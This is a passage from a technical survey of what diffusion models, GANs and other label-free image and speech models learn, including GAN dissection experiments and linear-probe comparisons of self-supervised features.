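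Training time also affects what a denoiser learns. The denoiser with the lowest possible loss on a finite training set reproduces that set, but training takes a long time to get there. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) explains this delay. Training shows the network each image many times with different added noise. In the paper's analysis, the network quickly learns patterns shared across images, but learns patterns specific to each image's noisy copies much more slowly. The gap between these two timescales grows in proportion to the number of images.

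As a U-Net, a convolutional network common in diffusion models, trained on 256 faces, the share of its generated images that were near-copies of training images rose from 0 to 86%. In another run, a penalty on patterns the network learns slowly kept that share at zero for 10,000 steps, compared with about 50% without the penalty, and did not worsen the test loss. What a denoiser learns therefore depends on when training stops, and stopping early on a large dataset favours reusable features.

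### Generative classifiers and shortcuts

On real data, the features that crowd out others are often shortcuts, which predict the label in the training set but fail elsewhere. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested whether a model of the whole input relies on them less. They trained a model of $p(x\mid y)$, the probability of an input given its label, and classified new inputs with Bayes' rule:

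$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \; p_\theta(x \mid y)\,p(y).$$

For images, the researchers used a diffusion model that receives the label as an extra input. To classify an image, they added noise to it many times, had the model remove the noise given each candidate label, and chose the label with the lowest average error. For text, they used a language model with the label at the start of each sequence.

Each of their five datasets has a known weakness. In Waterbirds, the background usually matches the type of bird. In CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, few of the blond people are men. Camelyon17 has tissue images from several hospitals, one of which is reserved for testing. FMoW has satellite images from different regions and years. In CivilComments, the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and mentions of some demographic groups act as a shortcut.

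The table gives accuracy in percent. "After the shift" means accuracy at the unseen hospital for Camelyon17 and accuracy on the worst-scoring group for the other datasets. The alternatives are three methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts.

| Dataset | Standard classifier, after the shift | Best alternative, after the shift | Generative classifier, after the shift | Standard classifier, ordinary test | Generative classifier, ordinary test |
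|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 | 88.8 | 96.8 |
| CelebA | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 | 92.4 | 91.2 |
| Camelyon17 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 | 95.2 | 98.3 |
| FMoW | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 | 51.1 | 62.8 |
| CivilComments | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 | 90.6 | 79.8 |

The generative classifier was the most accurate after every shift, although its lead over the best alternative on CelebA was only half a point. On CivilComments, its robustness came with a loss of almost 11 points of ordinary accuracy.

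Size does not seem to explain the advantage. The image diffusion model had 395 million weights and the smallest image classifier had 26 million, but larger classifiers did little or no better. On CivilComments, the generative model was smaller than the classifier. The diffusion model also worked on images compressed by a model that had already been trained on other data. When Li and colleagues replaced this compressor with PCA fitted to each dataset, the Waterbirds score fell to 61.7%, still far above any of the classifiers, and the Camelyon17 score rose to 93.8%.

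The gradient measurements fit the feature-competition account. In the standard classifier trained on CivilComments, the gradient from comments that the shortcut classifies correctly soon vanished. In the generative model it didn't, because the model can always raise the probability it assigns to a comment, even one it already classifies correctly.

All these generative models received labels during training, so the experiment tests the effect of modelling the input, not the effect of training without labels. Li and colleagues came closer to testing the latter when they trained language models with the same architecture in three ways on CivilComments. The model trained only to predict the label was 35.7% accurate on the worst group. The model trained to predict the text without the label, and then the label, was 35.4% accurate, and the one trained to predict the text from the label was 61.4%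 accurate.

Unlabelled modelling therefore added no robustness in this test, though it may have produced additional features. The network had to learn to predict the label, and it could do so from the shortcut whatever other features it had learned.

Generative classifiers don't always do better, either. Li and colleagues built artificial data with one reliable feature, one shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and more than 1,000 noise features. They compared logistic regression, which predicts the label directly, with linear discriminant analysis, which fits a Gaussian to each class. When the reliable feature had a standard deviation of 0.15 within each class, the generative method made almost no use of the shortcut after only 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to reach that point. When they raised the standard deviation to 0.6, the generative method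 did worse both on ordinary data and on examples where the shortcut failed. It relies more on features that vary little within a class, which helps only if the reliable feature is one of them.

### The order in which diffusion models learn

An objective that covers the whole input still doesn't teach a network everything at once. Linear autoencoders learn high-variance directions first, and a similar order appears in denoisers. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) studies denoisers that are linear at each noise level. In the simplest case, with one layer and weights that start at zero, the network multiplies the data along a direction of variance $s$ by

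$$a(t) = \frac{s}{s+\sigma^2}\left(1 - e^{-2(s+\sigma^2)t}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the added noise. Take the earlier two-coordinate example, in which the uninformative coordinate had a variance of 4 and the coordinate that separated the classes had a variance of 0.26. With a noise variance of 0.1, the uninformative coordinate gets halfway to its final factor 11 times sooner. With a noise variance of 10, the two develop at similar speeds, but even a fully trained network keeps only 2.5% of the class coordinate, compared with 29% of the other.

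The choice of noise level can also make a denoiser's features more useful for classification. *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling* (2025) analyses data in which only some components matter for the class. It derives an intermediate noise level at which the denoiser suppresses the irrelevant components most while preserving the relevant ones. Linear probes for the class were most accurate at that level.

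Nonlinear networks can learn more than variance, but they do so later in training. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, trained a U-Net on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and regularly tested it on real images and on Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance. For about the first 1,000 steps, it removed noise equally well from both, so it was not yet using anything beyond averages and pairwise correlations. After that, its error was lower on real images than on the Gaussian samples.

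To explain this order, they analysed a denoiser with one nonlinear unit. The data were much like those of Conde Mendes and colleagues, with one high-variance direction and one hidden direction. The number of examples needed to learn the high-variance direction grows roughly in proportion to the dimension $d$. If the factors along the two directions are independent, learning the hidden one takes at least on the order of $d^3$ examples. The push towards the hidden direction is proportional to the cube of the unit's current overlap with it, so at a starting overlap of 0.01 the push is about a millionth of its full strength.

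If the two factors are positively correlated and the initial overlaps have matching signs, learning the hidden direction also takes a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$, because the covariance then links it to the other direction.

Bardone and colleagues acknowledge that the U-Net learns far faster than the cubic requirement implies. Greyscale CIFAR-10 images have 1,024 pixels, so the requirement implies around a billion examples, yet the network was using more complex structure after about 1,000 steps. In real images, simple and complex statistics are presumably related, as in the correlated case. The theory also assumes that the length of the unit's weight vector is fixed. Without that constraint, a single unit's weights can shrink to zero, so that it learns nothing, though several wider or deeper networks in their experiments avoided this.

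### Rare classes and low-variance classes

Classes can affect the order of learning even when the network never receives their labels. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* examines this in flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which a network learns the velocities that carry noise to data. A deep linear model learned the clusters in its data one at a time, from largest to smallest, and the time each took was inversely proportional to its share of the data.

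In a ReLU network, the time to learn the smallest cluster was proportional to its share of the data raised to the power −0.72. Reducing a cluster from 16% of the data to 4% would lengthen its learning time by a factor of 2.7, compared with 4 in the linear model. If training stops before the network learns a small cluster, the result looks like mode collapse, although longer training would have fixed it.

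In *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues (2026) analysed a denoiser with fixed random first-layer weights, trained on a mixture of Gaussian classes. The variance within a class had the largest effect on the order in which the model learned the classes. The model learned high-variance classes first and also memorised them first. Class size had a weaker effect but could reverse the order when the imbalance was strong.

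They checked the predictions on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They trained U-Net diffusion models on sneakers, the class with the lowest pixel variance, paired with one of the other nine classes. A generated image counted as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. When the two classes were balanced, the model generally memorised higher-variance partners further ahead of the sneakers. Increasing the partner's share of the data generally narrowed the gap.

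The best time to stop training differs between classes, which is a problem for anyone who relies on early stopping to obtain reusable features. Changing the class proportions doesn't solve it, because in Nicoletti and colleagues' model a scarce class takes longer to learn but less time to memorise. Proportions that bring the learning times of two classes closer together move their memorisation times further apart.

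## What the parts of a trained GAN represent

The solvable models contain a few known features, so researchers can check which ones a network has learned. For a GAN that generates photographs, the features aren't known in advance. To find out what its units represent, researchers compare each unit's activity with the objects in the generated images. They then change the units and see what happens to the objects.

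### Naming a unit by its best match

Network dissection is a method for matching units to concepts. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applied it to a scene classifier and to GANs that generate scenes. A convolutional unit has one activation for each position on a coarse grid over the image, so its activity has a location as well as a strength.

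The method begins by stretching this grid to the size of the image and marking the positions where the activation is in the unit's top 1%, measured over all positions and images. A segmentation model, which is a separate network that assigns pixels to concepts, then marks the pixels that belong to a concept such as "tree". The score is the area with both marks divided by the area with at least one, called the intersection over union:

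$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{P\left[s_c = 1 \text{ and } a_u > t_u\right]}{P\left[s_c = 1 \text{ or } a_u > t_u\right]},$$

where $a_u$ is the unit's activation, $t_u$ is its top-1% threshold, and $s_c$ is 1 on pixels of concept $c$. If a unit is active on 100 pixels, trees cover 150, and 50 pixels are in both areas, the score is $50/200 = 0.25$. After scoring the unit against 1,825 concepts, the method names it after the concept with the highest score. Bau and colleagues ignored matches below 0.04.

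That cut-off is stricter than it looks, because the top-1% rule limits how high a score can be. If a concept covers a share $q$ of all pixels, even a perfectly placed unit can't score more than the smaller of $q$ and 0.01, divided by the larger. The maximum is 0.04 for a concept that covers a quarter of all pixels, and also for one that covers 0.04% of them. Scores for concepts of different sizes therefore aren't directly comparable. A unit that was active at random positions would score about 0.01 at most, so a score of 0.04 is well above chance.

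For a classifier, the segmentation model marks the input photograph. A generator has no input image, so the model marks the output picture instead. A generator's lampshade unit is active before the picture exists and is part of the calculation that draws the lampshade, so it doesn't detect lampshades.

### A GAN trained on kitchens

Bau and colleagues dissected a Progressive GAN, an image GAN trained on 2.21 million photographs of kitchens. It turns 512 random numbers into a picture through 15 convolutional layers. The matches between units and visual concepts were most varied in a middle layer, layer5, which has 512 units on a 16-by-16 grid. There the researchers counted 19 matches for objects, 41 for parts of objects, one for a material and six for colours.

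The count for parts needs some caution because most of the listed parts are halves of objects. To find units that specialise in parts, the researchers split the objects in each of the 335 classes into top, bottom, left and right halves, which account for about 1,340 of the 1,452 parts. A unit that matches the left half of an oven has a consistent relation to ovens, but few people would call that half a concept.

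*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), the earlier paper that introduced the method for generators, compared the layers of a GAN trained on images of living rooms. Almost no units in the first layer matched an object, apart from two that tended towards the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 had many units that matched objects and their parts, and from layer 10 onwards the units mostly matched materials, edges and colours. This order suits a network that starts with random numbers and ends with pixels.

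In a GAN that learned to draw bedrooms, the number of units that matched an object, part or material rose during training, as did their average score. When the designers gave the discriminator a measure of how much the images in a batch varied, the generator's units matched over 40% more distinct objects, parts and materials. This fits the earlier account of GANs, in which the generator learns only those differences that the discriminator can use.

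A unit that matches a concept may not be the only one that produces it. Bau and colleagues tested the kitchen GAN's unit 314, which matched windows, on 800 generated pictures with a large window and 800 without. A threshold on the unit's highest activation told the two groups apart with 78.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But some pictures had large windows even though the unit was inactive, so other units must be able to produce windows without it.

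### Removing trees and adding doors

Some units' activity could correlate with trees in the image without helping to draw them, since both might depend on something earlier in the network, such as a general layout for outdoor scenes. To test this, researchers can hold the random input fixed, change only those units, and run the remaining layers to produce the image. Any difference in the image must then come from the change to those units.

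Bau and colleagues took a GAN trained on photographs of churches and set 20 of the 512 units in layer4 to zero, choosing the units that best matched trees. Across 10,000 generated pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed in place, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

The units therefore help cause the trees, but not alone, because almost half of the tree area remained. The newly visible walls also show that the rest of the network can complete a building when the tree in front of it is removed. Bau and colleagues infer that the generator had already computed the hidden details. The later layers may instead have filled the gap only after the intervention, and we can't tell which happened from the pictures alone.

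*GAN Dissection* measures an intervention by comparing what happens when a set of units $U$ is forced on with what happens when it is forced off:

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}\left[s_c(x_{\text{on}})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[s_c(x_{\text{off}})\right].$$

This average causal effect is the difference in how often concept $c$ appears at a location. The researchers divide it by the concept's usual frequency to compare rare concepts with common ones. They also search for the set of units with the largest effect, because the units that best match a concept aren't necessarily the ones that contribute most to drawing it.

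Bau and colleagues switched off sets of 20 units in a GAN that generates conference rooms. Depending on the set, this removed most of the people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Bau and colleagues suggest that the GAN represents chairs as essential to a conference room. A simpler explanation is that more units contribute to tables and chairs. In a living-room GAN, for instance, 65 units in one layer matched sofas, so switching off 20 would leave most of those units active.

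The effect of forcing units on depended on the surroundings. In the church GAN, the researchers raised 20 door units to the same high values at different positions. A door usually appeared if the position was on a building, and its size and style suited the wall. Positions with an existing window worked especially well. Almost nothing happened on a tree or in the sky. The change in layer4 was the same everywhere, but it affected later layers more near buildings, so those layers must combine the door units' activity with what surrounds it.

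Adversarial training gives a reason for this dependence. If a generator put doors in the sky, the discriminator could easily tell its images from real ones, even if it drew the right number of doors. The same was true of the generator that paired digits at random.

Some units have clear effects but don't match any object. Bau and colleagues looked at the pictures that activated each unit most strongly and identified 20 units associated with visible flaws. Switching them off lowered the Fréchet distance, a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units barely changed it, to 43.17. People preferred the repaired pictures to the originals 72.4% of the time, and the ones with random units removed 49.9% of the time. The improvement therefore depended on which units the researchers removed, so a unit can have a specific effect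 without representing a concept anyone would want the network to learn.

### An airplane detector without an airplane label

The scene classifier that Bau and colleagues dissected had learned from 1.8 million photographs, each labeled with one of 365 scenes. Five of the labels related to aviation (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway), but none was "airplane", and photographs of these scenes don't always include an airplane. Even so, unit 150 in the last convolutional layer became an airplane detector, with an IoU of 0.09.

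The researchers then tested the unit on ImageNet, whose images and classes the network had not trained on. A single threshold on the unit's activation separated airliners and warplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, a measure that gives equal weight to images with and without airplanes. Airplanes help identify a scene, as beds help identify a bedroom, so detecting them would help the classifier even though nobody had labelled them.

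The classifier also relied on its concept units. For the class "ski resort", the four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. When the researchers removed these four, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important units lowered it to 53.5%, close to chance, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When the researchers kept those 20 and removed the other 492, ski-resort accuracy was 77.7%.

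Units in the last layer of this classifier matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. That is more objects and fewer parts than in the kitchen GAN, but it is weak evidence about how the two kinds of training differ, because the classifier saw hundreds of scene types and the GAN saw one. Both networks developed units for objects, even though the classifier had only scene labels and the GAN had neither scene nor object labels.

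### Directions in the generator's input

A feature of a generator can also be a direction in its random input. Moving the input along a randomly chosen direction usually changes several properties of the image at once. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, Voynov and Babenko (2020) aim to find directions whose effects are easy to tell apart, without labels for those effects.

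The method leaves the generator $G$ unchanged. It trains a matrix $A$, whose columns are $K$ candidate directions, together with a second network that sees two images, $G(z)$ and $G(z + \varepsilon A e_k)$. Here $e_k$ selects the $k$-th column and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the step. The second network has to name the direction and estimate the step:

$$\min_{A,R}\; \mathbb{E}_{z,k,\varepsilon}\left[L_{\text{cl}}(k,\hat k) + \lambda L_{\text{r}}(\varepsilon,\hat\varepsilon)\right].$$

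The first term penalises wrong guesses about the direction, and the second, with a weight of $\lambda = 0.25$, penalises errors in the size of the step. Two directions that both made a digit wider and bolder would be hard to distinguish, so training favours directions with different effects. Without the second term, the method also found useless directions that turned every image into the same picture.

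On handwritten digits, one candidate direction at first changed both the digit and the thickness of its strokes. By the end of training, it changed only the thickness. Stroke thickness is independent of the label, so a digit classifier does not need to learn it, but a generator must learn it to reproduce real handwriting.

Voynov and Babenko asked eleven people with experience in machine learning or computer vision whether each direction had a consistent effect on a single, easily understood property. The table gives the share of answers that were yes.

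| Images | Random directions | Single input coordinates | Learned directions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Anime faces | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Photographs of faces | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet objects | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The method helped greatly with digits and anime faces but hardly at all with photographs of faces, where random directions did almost as well. On ImageNet objects, the individual input coordinates were already nearly as interpretable as the learned directions. Generators therefore differ in how they arrange their features, so a search that succeeds with one may add little with another.

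BigGAN, the ImageNet generator, had one direction that turned the background white and left the main object in place. Voynov and Babenko used it to produce outlines of objects, then trained another network on them. On real photographs, that network's average error per pixel was 0.099 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *LatentCLR*, Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues (2021) used a different method to find a background-removal direction in BigGAN. They learned it on pictures of one kind of bird, the bulbul, and it also worked on other classes.

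BigGAN receives the class label as an extra input, so its features aren't label-free. But the random input $z$ is drawn independently of the class during training, so no direction in $z$ carries any information about the class. The label specifies the kind of object, and $z$ has to account for what the label leaves open, such as position, lighting and background.

PCA can also find usable directions. *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization* (2024) describes how an earlier method, GANSpace, applied PCA to the latent spaces of three image GANs. But PCA finds directions of large variance without identifying what they represent. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) point out in *StyleSpace Analysis* that users of such methods have to look through many directions and pick out the meaningful ones by hand.

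Wu and colleagues looked instead at StyleGAN2's style parameters, each of which adjusts one channel of one layer. For each parameter, they calculated which pixels would change most and checked whether these fell in the same region, such as the hair or the mouth, in most of 1,000 generated images. In a GAN trained on faces, 1,871 of 6,048 parameters passed this test. Most of these were in the middle layers, as in the kitchen GAN. Separate parameters controlled whether an ear was visible, what shape it was and whether it had an earring.

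The researchers also measured how close each number in the network comes to controlling only one attribute. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original random input scored 0.31, an intermediate code 0.54 and the style parameters 0.75. How tangled the generator appears therefore depends on which set of numbers is examined. The measurement, however, required 40 classifiers trained on human labels for attributes such as grey hair and smiling.

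### GANs trained on speech

When a GAN is trained on speech, researchers can test what its parts represent without image segmentation. Linguists have described the features that distinguish one sound from another, and researchers can measure many of them in a recording.

The simplest example in Beguš and Zhou's *Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers of CNNs trained on raw speech* is a GAN that turns 100 random numbers, each between −1 and 1, into about a second of sound. It was trained on 5,463 short pieces of English speech, of which 533 began with an [s] followed by another consonant, as in "spit", and the rest began with the consonant alone, as in "pit". No labels marked the difference. The GAN learned to produce both kinds. It also learned to shorten the puff of air after the "p" when an [s] comes before it, as English speakers do. This dependence between two features resembles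 the one between doors and walls.

Seven of the 100 inputs were strongly related to the presence of [s]. Setting one of them to −1, the edge of its training range, made [s] only modestly more common. At −15, 87% of the outputs contained [s], and at −25, 96% did. Moving the input gradually from 5 to −15 made the hiss of [s] appear and grow louder. The input clearly has a causal effect on [s], but the high percentages come from values far outside the training range. Within that range, this input is only one of several influences.

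Another GAN was trained on words with and without a prefix. When one input was set to −4.5, every output had the prefix, and at 4.5, 99% lacked it. Beguš and Zhou also describe a GAN that learned reduplication, in which a word repeats its opening syllable, so that "para" becomes "papara". This pattern is harder than a fixed prefix because the added syllable differs from word to word. The GAN had an extra input with two categories, and another network was trained to predict the category from the sound. The generator was also trained to make this prediction accurate, which rewarded it for making the two categories sound different. One category produced plain words 98% of the time, and the other produced reduplicated words 87% of the time.

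In *Unsupervised Learning and Representation of Mandarin Tonal Categories by a Generative CNN*, Schenck and Beguš (2025) used the same design to test whether a GAN could learn the four tones of Mandarin, which distinguish words by their pitch. They trained one model on male speakers, one on female speakers and one on both. In the real recordings, tone accounted for 26.7% of the variation in pitch. The category input accounted for 12% in the male model but only about 2% in each of the others. Only the male model consistently learned four fairly distinct tones, even though the researchers had set the number of categories to four in advance. They could not explain why the female model did worse, since the women's recordings had a wider range of pitch.

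*A Technique for Isolating Lexically-Independent Phonetic Dependencies in Generative CNNs* (2025) reports that earlier researchers could make a vowel more or less nasal by adjusting two inputs of a GAN together. It also describes an autoencoder that had only learned to reproduce individual sounds, but whose code contained evidence of general sound features.

Other speech models trained without labels also learn such features. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, studied such models using 96 languages. The difference between a model's representations of [d] and [t] gave a direction for voicing, the vibration of the vocal cords. Adding this direction to the representation of [p] produced [b], and adding more or less of it changed the degree of voicing continuously.

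### How far the names can be trusted

The GANs in these studies learned without object labels, but the researchers needed labels to name what they found. The image studies used a segmentation model trained on scenes in which people had outlined and named the objects. The generator never received the segmentation, so its units still arose without labels, but the method can find only concepts that people had labeled.

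The segmentation model is also imprecise. Its average IoU against human outlines was 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts, so a unit's modest score may partly reflect segmentation errors. The model also labeled sky, ground and buildings in distorted images from an older bedroom GAN. Those labels largely disappeared when Bau and colleagues excluded units associated with unrealistic images.

To test how much the automatic labels miss, people described all 512 units in one layer of a GAN that generates living rooms. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method gave 154 of these units a confident label, and for 149 of them, most of the people who checked the label judged it accurate. It missed the other 47, including a unit for the white bars above and below a widescreen picture, because the segmentation model had no matching category. People did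 not consistently use the same word for any of the remaining 311 units.

A longer list would recover some of the missing concepts. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) used a segmentation model that accepts any concept a user types in. On 512 units of a scene classifier, its scores were close to those from outlines drawn by people (0.079 against 0.070 for the strongest activations, and 0.212 against 0.219 for the weakest). But someone still has to think of the concept, so a feature with no name would remain unlabelled.

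The name a unit gets also depends on the activation threshold, so a unit called "airplane" at one threshold might be called "grey" at another. *Network Dissection* (2017), which introduced the method, counted a unit as active in its top 0.5% of positions instead of its top 1%. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that with a looser threshold, units match general things such as colours, textures and large regions instead of specific objects. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) also found that lowering the threshold favours some categories over others, and that the larger active area doesn't fully explain the change.

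Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 ways to score such names. They either deleted half of a concept's correct labels or added as many false ones, then checked whether the score fell. IoU passed both tests, but the very common procedure of asking people to judge only the images that activate a unit most did not. If a unit responds only to cats and dogs, those images all show animals, so the name "animal" gets a perfect score even though the unit does not respond to bears or monkeys.

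This weakness also affects the human check of the living-room GAN, because people saw only the top images. They called one unit "sofa", while the automatic method, which used 1,000 images, called it "ceiling". Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation, which uses the full range of activations, identified known concepts better than IoU did. They suggest that this is because a single threshold rarely suits all units, which fits the limits on IoU calculated above.

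When names can combine several concepts, such as "cat or car, and white", there are too many combinations to try them all, so the usual search keeps only the most promising few at each step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a search that always finds the best combination. When concepts overlapped, 10 to 40% of the names from the usual search were not the best available.

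Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, doubts that single units represent human concepts. He argues that a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing it takes away the network's ability to use the concept. In the classifiers he discusses, few units match any concept well, about three quarters of the concepts match no unit, and up to 37 units match "airplane". Removing a unit usually does little harm.

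The low scores are weaker evidence for this view than they seem, because the threshold limits them. The interventions support it more directly. No single unit in the church GAN accounts for trees, and the best 20 together account for only about half of the tree area. Freiesleben himself calls *GAN Dissection* a strong step in the right direction because it tests what units do. Its results suggest that a GAN represents trees or doors in groups of units and combines these groups with other information, so a unit's name describes only part of what that unit does.

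The kitchen GAN received no labels, but someone had already sorted its training photographs so that all of them showed kitchens. The label "kitchen" has zero entropy in this dataset because it is the same for every image, so it can't have taught the network to distinguish an oven from a window. Sorting does influence which features are worth learning, though. In *GAN Dissection*, the kitchen GAN had units for stoves and the conference-room GAN had units for seats. A GAN trained on an unsorted mixture of scenes would have to cover far more variation with the same number of units, and it might not give ovens any units of their own. BigGAN learned from a broad mixture of objects, but it had class labels, so it doesn't show what a GAN would learn from such a mixture without them.

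## How well features learned without labels predict classes

Linear probes and similar tests measure how well a network's features as a whole predict the class of an image, as in Song and colleagues' experiment with the right digit. Matching a unit to trees or doors shows only what one part of the network responds to. Photographs are a harder test than digits. GAN features became much better at predicting ImageNet classes between 2016 and 2019, but other label-free methods have since overtaken them. Plain autoencoders have done worse on photographs, apparently because most of the variation in pixels has little to do with what a photograph shows.

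### GAN features from 2015 to 2019

In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015), Radford, Metz and Chintala trained a GAN called DCGAN on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, without their labels. They then used features from every layer of the discriminator, 28,672 numbers per image, to train a linear classifier for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The classifier was 82.8% accurate, although the GAN had never trained on CIFAR-10. The best features from k-means, a simple clustering method, gave 82.0%, and a network that had learned to recognise altered copies of the same image gave 84.3%.

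DCGAN's features also helped when labels were scarce. With 1,000 labelled photographs of house numbers, a linear classifier trained on these features had a test error of 22.5%. A network with the same architecture, trained only on those photographs, had an error of 28.9%, though this was measured on validation images.

A discriminator is an awkward source of features because it needs none once the generator matches the data. *Adversarial Feature Learning* (Donahue, Darrell and Krähenbühl, 2016) therefore adds an encoder to the GAN and calls the design BiGAN. The encoder $E$ turns a real image $x$ into a code of the same kind as the generator's random input $z$. The discriminator receives either a real image with its code, $(x, E(x))$, or a generated image with the random input that produced it, $(G(z), z)$.

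BiGAN's encoder and generator have to invert each other if a perfect discriminator is not to tell their pairs apart. If the encoder gave a photograph of a dog a code from which the generator would draw a cat, that pair could only have come from the encoder, and the discriminator would identify it. Donahue and colleagues prove that the encoder and generator do invert each other at the optimum. BiGAN is therefore a kind of autoencoder, but its training never compares two images pixel by pixel.

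"Adversarial Feature Learning" trained BiGAN on ImageNet without labels and tested its encoder on PASCAL VOC, where the task is to decide which of 20 kinds of object a photograph contains. The table gives mean average precision in percent. For the first column of scores, the convolutional layers were frozen and only the three layers above them were trained on the VOC labels. For the second, the whole network was trained on those labels.

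| Source of the convolutional layers | Convolutional layers frozen | Whole network trained |
|---|---:|---:|
| Classifier trained on ImageNet labels | 78.8 | 78.3 |
| BiGAN encoder, higher-resolution input | 52.5 | 60.3 |
| BiGAN encoder | 48.7 | 58.9 |
| GAN discriminator | 40.5 | 56.4 |
| Weights set by k-means | 39.2 | 56.6 |
| Autoencoder | 16.0 | 53.8 |

With frozen layers, the autoencoder scored 16.0, which was 33 points below the BiGAN encoder. BiGAN scored 30 points below the classifier. The 16.0 probably understates the quality of the autoencoder's features, because the autoencoder scored 24.8 when the researchers left two of the upper layers random and trained only the last one. BiGAN scored 37.5 in that test. Training the whole network reduced the gap between the autoencoder and BiGAN to 5 points.

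On MNIST digits, however, the autoencoder did slightly better than BiGAN. Donahue and colleagues gave each test digit the label of the training digit with the most similar code. The label was correct 97.6% of the time for the autoencoder and 97.4% for BiGAN, so whatever makes autoencoders worse on photographs does not affect them on plain digits.

*Large Scale Adversarial Representation Learning* (Donahue and Simonyan, 2019) combined the BiGAN design with BigGAN's much stronger generator. A linear probe on the encoder of the resulting model, BigBiGAN, classified ImageNet images into 1,000 classes with 61.3% accuracy, compared with 31.0% for BiGAN. The best label-free method of the time scored about the same, at 61.0%.

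The encoder may account for as much of the progress since BiGAN as the better generator, which Donahue and Simonyan credit. In a smaller version of the model, cutting the generator's capacity to a third lowered probe accuracy from 48.1% to 43.6%. With the generator unchanged, a larger encoder with higher-resolution input and a higher learning rate raised accuracy from 48.1% to 60.2%.

BigBiGAN's reconstructions of a dog photograph often showed a different dog of a similar breed facing the same way, which suggests that its code keeps breed and pose but not every detail. The pixel error in such a reconstruction is large, so an autoencoder trained on squared error would have to avoid it. BigBiGAN's objective doesn't measure distance in pixels, so its code can leave out the exact arrangement of the fur.

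### Label-free methods in 2025 and 2026

*A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) describes four kinds of label-free training. A masked autoencoder receives part of an image and predicts the missing pixels, while in diffusion-style training a network learns to remove Gaussian noise. JEPA also hides part of the image but predicts another network's features of the hidden part instead of its pixels. In DINO, a student network and a teacher network receive differently altered copies of an image, such as two crops, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

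The table compares linear probes for ImageNet classes. The last five figures come from *DINOv3* (2025). The figure for masked autoencoders comes from *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024).

| Model | Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---:|
| BiGAN | GAN with an encoder | 31.0 |
| BigBiGAN | Larger GAN with an encoder | 61.3 |
| Masked autoencoder | Predicting hidden pixels | 70 |
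| DINOv2 | Matching altered copies | 87.3 |
| DINOv3 | Matching altered copies | 88.4 |
| AIMv2 | Predicting pixels and text | 87.9 |
| Perception Encoder | Matching images with text | 89.3 |
| ViT-22B | Class labels | 89.5 |

Chen and colleagues' diffusion models scored about the same as BigBiGAN. DINOv3 scored about 27 points higher than BigBiGAN and only about a point lower than ViT-22B, whose developers used a slightly different test. On a benchmark of plant and animal species, DINOv3 scored 89.8%, nearly 3 points higher than Perception Encoder.

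These models differ in size and data as well as in objective, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from the objective. DINOv3 has 7 billion weights, far more than BigBiGAN. Its training images were also unusually well suited to the test. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* that the developers of DINOv2 and DINOv3 used benchmark images to search for similar training images, and also added images from the benchmarks' own training sets, some of them up to 100 times. DINOv3 received no class labels, but the choice of ImageNet classes still influenced its training images, much as sorting photographs by room influenced those of the kitchen GAN.

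The training objective probably matters too. Cropping a photograph or changing its colours usually leaves the object recognisable, so a network that has to give matching outputs for two versions of the same photograph benefits from features of the object and gains little from features of the exact pixels. The designers choose the alterations, and in doing so they judge what the network should ignore. Pixel reconstruction involves much less of that judgement, and a network trained on it has to account for every pixel.

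### Class information in low-variance directions

A linear autoencoder with a narrow code keeps the directions of greatest variance, as PCA does. Balestriero and LeCun tested how useful those directions are for recognising objects. They used TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of photographs at 64 by 64 pixels. They ranked the principal components of the pixels by variance, kept only the top or only the bottom components of each image, and trained a convolutional classifier on the filtered images.

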